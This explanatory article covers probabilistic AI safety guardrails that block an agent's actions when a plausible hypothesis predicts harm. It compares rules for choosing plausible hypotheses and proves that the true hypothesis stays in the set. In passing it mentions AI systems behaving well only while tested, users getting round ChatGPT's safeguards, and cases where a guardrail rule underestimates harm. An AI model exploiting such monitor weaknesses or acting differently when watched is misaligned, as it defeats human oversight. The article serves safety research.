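# Choosing which plausible hypotheses an AI safety guardrail should guard against

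## What the guardrail does and why it must define "plausible"

An AI safety guardrail checks an AI system's outputs or actions while the system is running and blocks some of them before they take effect. One kind uses many competing hypotheses about how the world works. When an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by running code or operating machinery) proposes an action, the guardrail calculates how likely harm would be under each hypothesis and rejects the action if harm is too likely under any sufficiently plausible one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed this kind of guardrail in 2024 and has since proved theorems about it with several co-authors.

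The theorems don't specify how plausible a hypothesis must be before it can block an action, so whoever builds the guardrail must decide. Setting the threshold too high may exclude the one true hypothesis. If it is too low, some far-fetched hypothesis will nearly always predict that the action ends badly, and the agent can do almost nothing.

### How a single check runs

An agent running a water-treatment works might propose raising the dose of a disinfectant above any level used there before. The guardrail receives the proposal and its context, such as the current readings and the history, and estimates the probability that the action leads to harm. It accepts the action only if this estimate is no higher than the harm limit, C. Otherwise, the agent has to choose another action. In the simulations in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024),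 the guardrail removes rejected actions from the agent's options, and the run ends if none remain.

Harm here either happens (H = 1) or doesn't (H = 0). This keeps the arithmetic simple, since one probability is enough to describe the risk, but H doesn't measure severity. If the definition covers both a rash and a death, both count the same. Developers don't necessarily have to define harm formally. They could describe it in ordinary language, and if it's uncertain what the words cover, the rival accounts can differ on that too.

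C applies to one action at a time, so the risk over many actions can be much higher than C. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.1, end in harm about 93% of the time. With C = 0.05, the value used in the example below, 25 actions right at the limit would still end in harm about 72% of the time (if the risks are independent). A real guardrail against catastrophe would need a far lower limit. The example uses 0.05 only to keep the numbers readable.

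Developers already test AI systems before release, but they cannot test every situation in advance. They also learn much less from a passed test than from a failed one, which shows that something is wrong. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tests as spot checks. Conditions in use can differ from those in the test, and attackers can try things that the testers never thought of. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well during the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites the case of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. A guardrail that checks every action only has to judge the situation at hand, though it has to do so every time and fast enough to be useful.

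### Where the proposal comes from

In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio asked whether a provably safe AI would be possible with unlimited computing power. His main worry was an AI that is confidently wrong about danger. The usual training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data, typically a neural network whose workings nobody can read, even when many other explanations would fit equally well. If that explanation is wrong about a lethal risk, the system will show no sign of doubt. Bengio proposed an AI that, like a careful scientist, considers every explanation the evidence has not ruled out. It could then act safely by avoiding any action for which at least one plausible hypothesis predicts major harm.

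The 2024 paper turned this rule into theorems and tested it on a small simulated task. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published the paper in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) the following July.

The work is part of a wider programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Such systems combine a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In Bengio's guardrail, the weighted collection of hypotheses is the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the comparison with C serves as the verifier.

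Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the "Scientist AI". According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, the Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The guardrail's design has changed, which matters for the choice of hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which a single predictor gives one overall probability of harm that already combines the competing explanations according to their weights. The guardrail compares this probability with the probability of harm if the system gave no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) reaches a threshold. In a toy example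 from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds it.

In this newer procedure, each hypothesis, even an unlikely one, has influence only in proportion to its weight. The procedure doesn't search for the most alarming plausible hypothesis, and there is no longer a cutoff for which hypotheses count, so it depends entirely on the weights being right.

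### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise and how likely harm is. (The 2024 paper uses the word "theory", and "world model" is also common.) For any action in any situation, a hypothesis must give probabilities for what happens next, and the harm probability follows from these. Suppose that under some hypothesis the higher dose of disinfectant has a 0.04 chance of corroding a pipe, and that half of such corrosions would make someone ill. If nothing else can cause harm, the harm probability is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

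Each hypothesis starts with a probability before the data come in, its prior. Bengio's essay suggests giving more prior probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, though other choices are possible and the results can depend on them heavily. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that in fact came in. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales, so that the results add up to 1. For a hypothesis $h_i$ and data $D$:

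$$P(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(D \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D \mid h_j)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are taken into account.

Suppose three hypotheses have priors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and each assigns a probability of 0.2 to the records of the water works. Multiplying each prior by 0.2 gives 0.18, 0.016 and 0.004, which add up to 0.2. Dividing each product by this total gives posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same as the priors. Data that all the hypotheses explain equally well therefore don't change their probabilities. If the third hypothesis had assigned the records a probability of 0.1 instead, its product would have been 0.002 and the total 0.198, so its posterior would have fallen to about 0.010.

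Evidence can quickly favor one hypothesis over another, because the likelihoods of independent observations multiply. If a hypothesis makes each observation half as probable as a rival does, ten observations reduce its odds against that rival by a factor of about a thousand. But this only helps where the hypotheses make different predictions about the data collected. Two hypotheses can agree about every dose the works has ever used and predict opposite results for a dose that nobody has tried. Bengio's essay makes a similar point, that even unlimited passive observation can fail to rule out several causal models, which may predict different results when someone intervenes. A guardrail will often face this problem, because an agent that proposes to do something new is proposing to intervene.

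### The committee

The guardrail must turn many harm probabilities into one decision. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people who have different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. When someone proposes an action, each member gives a probability that it will cause harm.

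The committee could count all its members equally. Suppose nineteen of its twenty members put the probability of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.90. A show of hands would favour acting by nineteen to one. Averaging the probabilities gives the dissenter more influence, but the average is still only about 0.046, which is below a limit of 0.05. If the dissenter has the correct theory, the committee will have approved an action with a 90% chance of causing harm.

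Someone who considers each member equally likely to be right should use the average and put the probability of harm at 0.046. But this number reflects their uncertainty about which member is right, and it can be far below the actual probability of harm.

Alternatively, the committee could use the highest of its twenty members' figures. One member's figure is correct, so the highest can't be lower than the true probability of harm. If the highest figure is below C, the committee can be sure that the true probability is also below C, without knowing which member is right.

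This argument needs no statistics, but it does require the correct member to be present. The corresponding assumption for the guardrail is realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 forum note on the paper, mainly criticizes this assumption, arguing that the bound guarantees nothing if the assumption fails.

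If the guardrail judges actions by the most pessimistic hypothesis, it can also block too much. A single hypothesis that rates every action as harmful can stop every action, and a guardrail that considers thousands of hypotheses will probably include some like that. But hypotheses are not equally credible, and the posterior measures their relative credibility. Bengio and colleagues therefore include a hypothesis only if its posterior weight is large enough relative to the others. The included hypotheses form the plausible set, and the worst-case rule judges an action by the highest harm probability that any of them assigns to it. The bound holds as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set.

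### Three hypotheses about one action

Suppose the guardrail at the water works has three hypotheses about the higher dose. Under hypothesis 1, the dose is nearly harmless. Under hypothesis 2, it sometimes corrodes a pipe, with the harm probability of 0.02 worked out above. Under hypothesis 3, the disinfectant reacts with something in the water above a certain concentration and forms a toxic product. The works has never gone near that concentration, so all three hypotheses fit its records equally well and their posteriors equal their priors. The harm limit C is 0.05.

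| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability of the action | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 |
| **Average over all three** | | | **0.0205** |
| **Worst case over all three** | | **0.90** | |

The averaging rule judges an action by its average harm probability across all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average is 0.0205 for the higher dose, so the rule accepts it. The worst-case rule uses the highest harm probability among the three hypotheses, which is 0.90, and rejects the dose. Hypothesis 3 accounts for almost nine-tenths of the average, but its weight of 0.02 is too small to push the average over the limit.

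Once hypothesis 3 is in the plausible set, its weight makes no difference under the worst-case rule. The answer would be 0.90 whether the weight were 0.02 or 0.5. Without hypothesis 3, the worst case drops to 0.02, which comes from hypothesis 2, and the guardrail accepts the dose. Rejecting the dose would be overcautious if hypothesis 1 is true, because it would give up whatever good the dose would have done to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk. If hypothesis 3 is true, accepting the dose will very likely poison people.

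Bengio's 2024 essay could support either counting hypothesis 3 as plausible or excluding it. The essay first describes plausible hypotheses as those that remain compatible with the data, and a little later as those with a high posterior probability. Hypothesis 3 is exactly as compatible with the data as hypothesis 1, but its posterior probability is one in fifty.

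## Rules for choosing the plausible hypotheses

The two readings of "plausible" in Bengio's essay lead to different selection rules, and later papers use still others. At the water works, the guardrail rejects the higher dose if and only if hypothesis 3 counts as plausible. Nearly every rule includes a number that the builder sets in advance, so it's useful to ask which values make hypothesis 3 count.

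### Covering a share of the weight

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns from rewards and plans for the worst case. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share, the coverage β. Then it follows the plan whose lowest expected reward, across the hypotheses taken, is as high as possible. A guardrail would look for the highest harm probability instead of the lowest reward, but it can select hypotheses in the same way. If $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ are the posterior weights in order, the rule keeps the first $k$ hypotheses, where $k$ is the smallest number with

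$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k > \beta$$

Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". At the water works, hypothesis 1 alone has a weight of 0.90, which is below 0.95, and adding hypothesis 2 brings the total to 0.98. The rule stops there, and the guardrail accepts the dose. Raising β can add hypotheses but never removes any. With β = 0.99, the rule also includes hypothesis 3, and the guardrail rejects the dose.

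The rule always includes any hypothesis with a posterior above 1 − β. Without that hypothesis, the others would total less than β, so the rule couldn't have stopped yet. A builder who wants to include every hypothesis with a posterior above one in a thousand can therefore set β = 0.999.

Whether the rule includes a hypothesis lighter than that depends on the rest of the ranking, sometimes arbitrarily. Suppose the top hypothesis has a weight of 0.949, and 5,100 others share the remaining 0.051 equally, at 0.00001 each. With β = 0.95, the top hypothesis falls just short, so the rule adds 101 of the others, and which 101 it adds depends on how the software breaks ties. If the top hypothesis had a weight of 0.951, the rule would add none. This would hardly matter if the guardrail averaged over the hypotheses, but under the worst-case rule any one of those 101 can block the action.

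### The relative cutoff

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, compare each hypothesis with the ones above it instead. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at least as high, itself included:

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

Bengio and colleagues adopted this rule for their guardrail. To apply it, divide each weight by the running total:

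- Hypothesis 1: 0.90 / 0.90 = 1
- Hypothesis 2: 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082
- Hypothesis 3: 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02

A hypothesis is in the plausible set if its ratio is at least α. With α = 0.05, the set contains hypotheses 1 and 2, and the guardrail accepts the dose. With α = 0.01, it contains all three, and the guardrail rejects the dose. So a more cautious builder would lower α, but would raise β under the coverage rule.

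The ratio can't increase further down the ranking, since the weights don't grow and the running total doesn't shrink. Once one hypothesis fails, all those below it fail too. The 5,100 tiny hypotheses have ratios of about 0.00001 or less, so an α of 0.02 excludes them whether the top hypothesis weighs 0.949 or 0.951.

The set is never empty, because the top hypothesis always has a ratio of 1 and α is at most 1. It is also finite, even if the guardrail starts with infinitely many hypotheses. To see why, write $S_n$ for the running total after $n$ hypotheses. If hypothesis $n$ is in the set, it accounts for at least a share α of $S_n$, so the hypotheses above it account for at most a share 1 − α. Each new member therefore multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the set has $N$ members, then

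$$1 \ge S_N \ge \frac{w_1}{(1-\alpha)^{N-1}}$$

The total cannot exceed 1, so this growth has to stop. With a top weight of 0.90 and α = 0.02, at most six hypotheses can be included, however many candidates there are. If the top weight is 0.001, the limit is 342.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used a far smaller α in their toy example. Their program imitates a travel agency employee who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and its hypotheses are about half a million models of how the employee chooses. The program makes each possible recommendation with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. For example, when the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, the program used 0.11. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the program asks the employee with the remaining probability. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, it asked about 487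 times on average in runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, because of the guarantee described in the next section.

In Bengio and colleagues' simulations, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected anything, and one with α close to 0 rejected almost every action.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cutoff to restrain an AI system that is learning to maximize a reward. The usual method penalizes the system for deviating from a model that imitates trusted humans. But an imitator that averages over all hypotheses gives some probability to actions the humans would never take, because it can't rule them out, and the system can exploit this. The paper proposes instead using the lowest probability that any hypothesis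 in the "top set" gives to an action, so the system can't take an action that even one of those hypotheses rules out.

(The letter α doesn't always mean this cutoff. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, it stands for the newer guardrail's log-odds threshold.)

### A fixed floor

The simplest rule keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at or above a fixed floor. This is one way to make Bengio's "high posterior probability" precise. A floor of 0.05 keeps hypotheses 1 and 2, and a floor of 0.01 keeps all three.

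If the floor and α are the same number, the relative cutoff keeps every hypothesis that the floor keeps. The running total is never more than 1, so a weight of at least α is also at least α times the running total. The relative cutoff can also keep hypotheses that the floor excludes. If the floor and α are both 0.081, hypothesis 2, which weighs 0.08, is below the floor but above the relative cutoff of 0.081 × 0.98 ≈ 0.079.

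That difference is tiny because hypothesis 1 has most of the weight. When the weight is spread thinly, the two rules can give completely different results. If 1,000 hypotheses each have a weight of 0.001, a floor of 0.02 excludes all of them. The worst case over an empty set is undefined, and software that treats it as zero would accept every action, just when it is least clear from the evidence which hypothesis is true.

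The relative cutoff with α = 0.02 keeps 50 of the thousand equally credible hypotheses, since the ratio of the $n$th hypothesis is 1/$n$. This is better than keeping none, but I wouldn't call it satisfactory, because only the tie-breaking order separates those 50 from the other 950. An α of 0.001 would keep all 1,000. The same problem can arise when somebody splits one hypothesis into many variants, which is one way the prior affects the result.

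Statisticians also use a cutoff relative to the top hypothesis alone. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) builds on Madigan and Raftery's 1994 method, which keeps the models whose posterior exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest posterior. Madigan and Raftery set the fraction at one twentieth. This rule would keep all 1,000 equal hypotheses. With the same fraction, this rule keeps every hypothesis that the relative cutoff keeps, because the running total is never smaller than the top weight.

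At the water works, the cutoff is 0.045 (a twentieth of 0.90), so the window keeps hypothesis 2 and drops hypothesis 3. The 2014 paper uses the window to save computation when averaging forecasts, on the grounds that most models have too little weight to affect the result much. This reasoning can fail badly for rare disasters. Dropping hypothesis 3 lowers the average harm probability of the higher dose from 0.0205 to about 0.0026.

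### Fit to the data alone

Bengio's other reading, compatibility with the data, doesn't involve the prior. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise rule of this kind, which keeps a hypothesis if the ratio of its likelihood to that of the best-fitting hypothesis reaches a threshold. One advantage is that nobody has to specify a prior, which is hard to do well for complex models.

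Ten flips of a fair coin illustrate the threshold. Suppose six come up heads, so the best-fitting value for the chance of heads is 0.6. The observed sequence has a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.00119 under that value and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the true value, 0.5. The ratio of the second probability to the first is about 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the true value and a threshold of 0.8 includes it. Lowering the threshold makes the set of plausible hypotheses more likely to contain the truth, but it also makes the set larger and its predictions less precise.

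In some cases the threshold corresponds to a confidence level. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) cites Wilks' theorem (1938), which implies that, with enough data and under certain regularity conditions, the set is approximately a confidence region for the true model. For a single unknown number, such as the coin's chance of heads, a threshold of about 0.15 gives a 95% region. The theorem doesn't help at the water works, because there are three separate hypotheses and the data don't distinguish them at all.

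All three hypotheses give the works' records a probability of 0.2, so each has a ratio of 1 and stays in the set even at the strictest threshold. The guardrail rejects the dose at every threshold. If hypothesis 3 had given the records a probability of 0.1, its ratio would have been 0.5, and any threshold above 0.5 would have removed it.

Under this rule, only data can remove a hypothesis. Someone could invent a hypothesis that agrees with hypothesis 1 about every dose the works has used and predicts disaster for every other dose. It would fit the records perfectly, so no threshold would exclude it. Relative likelihood on its own therefore looks like a poor choice for a guardrail that is supposed to allow anything new, though it can be useful for prediction.

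### Weight times harm

Bengio's essay also contains a test that looks at credibility and harm together. It rejects an action if the guardrail can find any hypothesis $h_i$ for which

$$P(h_i, \text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{context}, D) > \text{threshold}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the action causes harm. This is the product of the posterior weight and the harm probability, and it equals 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.018 for hypotheses 1, 2 and 3. Hypothesis 3 blocks the dose if the threshold is 0.01, but no hypothesis blocks it if the threshold is 0.05.

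To be more cautious than averaging, this test needs a threshold well below the harm limit C. The average harm probability is the sum of all the products, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If the threshold were C, the test would accept everything that the averaging rule accepts, and sometimes more. The product also can't exceed the weight of the hypothesis, so at a threshold of 0.02 or more, hypothesis 3 could never block anything, even if it made harm certain.

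Bengio and colleagues also studied a version whose only threshold is C. The guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest product and judges the action only by that hypothesis's harm probability. For the higher dose, this is hypothesis 3, with a product of 0.018. Its harm probability is 0.90, so the guardrail rejects the dose.

This version can give strange verdicts. Take a second action that is just like the higher dose, except that its harm probability under hypothesis 1 is 0.04 instead of 0.001:

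| | Higher dose | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Product for hypothesis 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0360 |
| Product for hypothesis 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Product for hypothesis 3 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| Harm probability under the hypothesis with the largest product | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Verdict of the largest-product rule | Reject | Accept |
| Average harm probability | 0.0205 | 0.0556 |
| Verdict of the averaging rule | Accept | Reject |

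The second action is at least as dangerous as the first under every hypothesis, yet the largest-product rule rejects the first and accepts the second. The averaging rule accepts the first and rejects the second.

Bengio and colleagues proved that the largest-product rule doesn't underestimate harm once there is enough data, if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source and no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of observations. By then the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight. But the works' records never favor one of its three hypotheses over the others, so more of the same records wouldn't help. Without the independence assumption, the researchers proved only a weaker bound based on the largest product, which can exceed 1 and is then uninformative. They recommend the relative cutoff instead, although they expect that set to be much harder to approximate.

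### Why looking at harm makes a difference

Coverage, the relative cutoff, the fixed floor and relative likelihood all determine the plausible set before anyone proposes an action. The water works could draw up its list once, have its chemists debate it, and use it for every proposal until new data arrive. Changing the proposal or the harm limit would not change the list. Because the list stays the same, raising a harm probability can never lower the worst case, so the reversal in the table above can't happen.

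A rule that multiplies weight by harm has no such list. Hypothesis 3 decides the verdict on the higher dose but not on the second action, and it would not affect a decision about repainting the pump house if it predicts no harm from that. The weight a hypothesis needs to decide the verdict depends on what it and the other hypotheses predict about the action. For the higher dose, hypothesis 3 needs a weight of only about 0.0018 to have the largest product, because hypothesis 2 has a product of 0.0016 and 0.0016 / 0.90 ≈ 0.0018.

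Choosing hypotheses by both credibility and predicted harm lets the guardrail ignore unlikely hypotheses that predict no harm and concentrate on the alarming ones. With the largest-product version, nobody has to pick a cutoff. But people can't discuss whether a hypothesis is too far-fetched to count without also discussing a particular action. A builder who wants to settle that question separately, and have others check the answer, needs a rule based only on credibility.

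For the higher dose, with C = 0.05, the rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What it looks at | Dial | Accepts the dose | Rejects the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Posterior | β | β below 0.98 | β of 0.98 or more |
| Relative cutoff | Posterior | α | α above 0.02 | α of 0.02 or less |
| Fixed floor | Posterior | Floor | Floor above 0.02 (above 0.90 the set is empty) | Floor of 0.02 or less |
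| Relative likelihood | Likelihood | Threshold | Never | At every setting |
| Weight times harm, with a threshold | Posterior and harm | Threshold | Threshold of 0.018 or more | Threshold below 0.018 |
| Weight times harm, largest product | Posterior and harm | None | Never | Always |

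## The proof that the true hypothesis stays in the set

At the water works, a relative cutoff α of 0.02 or less puts hypothesis 3 in the plausible set today, but new data will change the weights. If hypothesis 3 is true, a few misleading readings could lower its weight enough to remove it from the set, and the guardrail's worst-case estimate could then be far below the real danger. A useful guarantee has to make this very unlikely whenever the guardrail might check an action.

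Bengio and colleagues proved one guarantee for independent observations from an unchanging source and another for observations that can depend on everything that happened before. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent, and a guardrail needs the second, more general guarantee. The independent case is simpler and shows why evidence tends to favor the true hypothesis.

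### Independent observations

Suppose the chemists at the works start testing small samples of water at the new concentration in the laboratory. Hypothesis 3 predicts that half of the samples will test positive for the toxic product. Hypotheses 1 and 2 both predict that one in ten will, because the test sometimes gives a false alarm. Since they make the same prediction, we can treat them as a single hypothesis with a weight of 0.98. The odds against hypothesis 3 start at 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1.

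If hypothesis 3 is true, about half the samples will be positive. A positive result is five times as probable under hypothesis 3 as under the rival, so it divides the odds against hypothesis 3 by 5. A negative result multiplies them by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). After four positive and four negative results, the odds have fallen from 49 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1. With more samples, the weight of hypothesis 3 approaches 1.

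The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind in 1949. If the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the observations are independent draws from the true hypothesis, and no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of observations, the posterior converges to the truth with probability 1. As *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) points out, there can be exceptions, but only among hypotheses whose total prior is zero. If the hypotheses form a finite or countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), the posterior therefore converges to the truth whenever the truth has a prior above zero, because if a hypothesis with a prior of 0.02, say, were an exception, the exceptions would have a total prior of at least 0.02.

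Once the truth has more than half of the total weight, it outranks every rival. Let N be the number of observations after which it outranks them for good. From then on, the largest-product rule from the previous section can't understate the harm. Write $w_*$ for the posterior weight of the true hypothesis and $r_*$ for its harm probability, and write $\tilde w$ and $\tilde r$ for the weight and harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product. Then

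$$w_*\,\tilde r \;\ge\; \tilde w\,\tilde r \;\ge\; w_*\,r_*$$

The left inequality holds because no weight is larger than $w_*$, and the right one because no product is larger than $\tilde w\,\tilde r$. Dividing by $w_*$ gives $\tilde r \ge r_*$, so the harm probability the rule uses for the action is at least as high as the true one.

Before N, the rule can fail badly. For the second action in the previous section, hypothesis 1 had the largest product and gave a harm probability of 0.04. If hypothesis 3 is true, the actual probability is 0.90.

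Nobody knows N in advance, because it depends on which hypothesis is true and on the observations that come in. If hypothesis 3 predicted a positive result in 50% of samples and the rival in 49%, it would typically take about 19,500 samples to make the odds even, instead of eight. Bengio and colleagues give no general rate, although they note that rates follow from extra assumptions about the prior and the hypotheses. Nobody can tell from the weights that N has passed either, because a false hypothesis can have a weight of 0.98 for a long time before the true hypothesis overtakes it.

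### Following one over the weight

When observations depend on the past, the posterior may never converge to the true hypothesis. For example, the agent might stop doing anything informative after the first day. But the posterior weight of the true hypothesis is still unlikely to fall very far.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of this weight, $W = 1/w_*$. A weight of 0.2 gives W = 5, and a weight of 0.0001 gives W = 10,000, so W is very large when the true hypothesis has almost no weight. Bengio and colleagues show that if the data come from the true hypothesis, W does not rise on average with the next observation, whatever data came before.

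A case with two hypotheses shows why. Suppose the truth has a weight of 0.2 and its only rival has 0.8, so W is 5. The next reading will be either high or normal:

| Next reading | Probability under the truth | Probability under the rival | New weight of the truth | New W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 1/3 | 3 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60) = 1/7 | 7 |

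The readings come from the true hypothesis, so each result has a probability of 0.5. The average new value of W is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5, which is the same as the old value.

This works for any numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of some outcome under the truth and $q$ its probability under the rival. By Bayes' rule, the new value of W after this outcome is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_*\,p + (1-w_*)\,q}{w_*\,p}$$

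To get the average, multiply this by $p$, the probability that the outcome really happens, and add up over all outcomes. The $p$ in the denominator cancels:

$$\sum p \cdot W_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{w_*}\sum \big[\,w_*\,p + (1-w_*)\,q\,\big] = \frac{1}{w_*}$$

The last step holds because the values of $p$ and the values of $q$ each add up to 1. An outcome counts most against the true hypothesis when that hypothesis gives it a low probability, which also means the outcome rarely happens.

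The average of W can also fall. Suppose the rival instead gives probabilities of 0.25 to a high reading, 0.5 to a normal one and 0.25 to a sensor failure, which is impossible under the truth. The new W is 3 after a high reading and 5 after a normal one, so its average is 4. A sensor failure would reduce the weight of the truth to zero, but it never happens.

The calculation is the same with more than one rival, except that $q$ is the average of the rivals' probabilities, weighted by their posteriors. It also doesn't require independence, since $p$ and $q$ can depend on the whole history, including the agent's actions.

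A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, given its history. If it stays level on average, it is also a martingale. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains both in terms of betting. A gambler's wealth is a martingale if every bet is fair, and a supermartingale if each bet is either fair or favors the house.

The proof follows W rather than the weight itself because the truth's weight can rise on average and still fall almost to zero most of the time. In the table, the average weight of the truth rises from 0.2 to about 0.238, and *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that each new observation raises this weight on average whenever the data come from the truth. But a weight that went from 0.2 to 1 a fifth of the time and almost to zero the rest of the time would still average at least 0.2. W would then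 become enormous four-fifths of the time, which the result about W rules out.

### Ville's inequality

The result so far concerns averages, but the guardrail needs a limit on how bad things can ever get. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding. If the truth has a prior of 0.02, a share costs 50 at the start. Suppose an investor buys one and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 5,000, which is 100 times the starting price. If the chance of this were more than 1%, the plan would bring in more than 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 on average, which is more than the share cost. But the price is never expected to rise, so no rule for when to sell can produce an expected profit. The chance that the price ever reaches 5,000 is therefore at most 1%.

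This argument requires the supermartingale to have a lower bound. Otherwise, rare but enormous losses could balance frequent gains. A gambler with unlimited credit who doubles the stake after each loss is sure to come out ahead eventually, even though every bet is fair. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) states the classic result for supermartingales with a lower bound. W can't fall below 1 because a weight can't exceed 1.

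Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. As Ramdas and colleagues recount, he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, since a gambler who starts with one unit of money and keeps betting until he wins the casino's entire capital has little chance of succeeding. For a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at $W_0$, and for any positive number λ,

$$P(W \text{ ever reaches } \lambda) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}$$

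$W_0$ is 1 divided by the prior of the truth. Choosing λ = 1 / (δ × prior) makes the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure probability. W reaches λ exactly when the weight of the truth falls to δ times its prior. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. If hypothesis 3 is true and δ is 0.01, its weight stays at 0.0002 or above with probability at least 99%.

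This guarantee covers the whole run, however long it is. A guarantee that held with 99% probability at each check separately would be much weaker, since 300 independent checks would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues describe a similar problem in research, where scientists who keep collecting data until a result looks significant get too many false positives. A guarantee that holds at all times applies even if someone looks at the data before choosing when to rely on it. This matters for a guardrail because the agent chooses when to propose an action and might do so just when the true hypothesis has its lowest weight.

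### How small the cutoff has to be

The relative cutoff keeps every hypothesis with a weight of at least α. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, that hypothesis therefore stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues had proved a version of this for their imitation program, where the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by that model's prior.

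With δ = 0.01, the example gives these limits:

| If the truth is | Its prior | α must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

A builder who doesn't know which hypothesis is true needs an α below 0.0002 for the theorem to cover whichever one it is. The values tried in the previous section are far larger. With α = 0.01, hypothesis 3 is in the set today, but the theorem allows up to a 50% chance that it drops out later if it is true. With α = 0.05, the limit is 250%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%.

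A realistic guardrail would consider many more hypotheses, each with a smaller prior. If the truth has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α must be below 10⁻⁸. With an α just under this limit, the set can contain about a hundred million hypotheses, because the $n$th hypothesis in the ranking has a ratio of at most 1/$n$. Any one of them can block an action. Builders also have to estimate the prior of the truth to set α, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on how to do this.

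In their travel agency example, α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all 531,441 models had equal priors, the chance that the true model would ever drop out of the set was at most about five in a billion.

The proof uses only the fact that the plausible set contains every hypothesis with a weight above α. This is also true of the sets produced by a fixed floor of α and by the coverage rule with β = 1 − α. All three rules therefore have the same guarantee, and a builder has to choose between them on other grounds, such as how many extra hypotheses they include.

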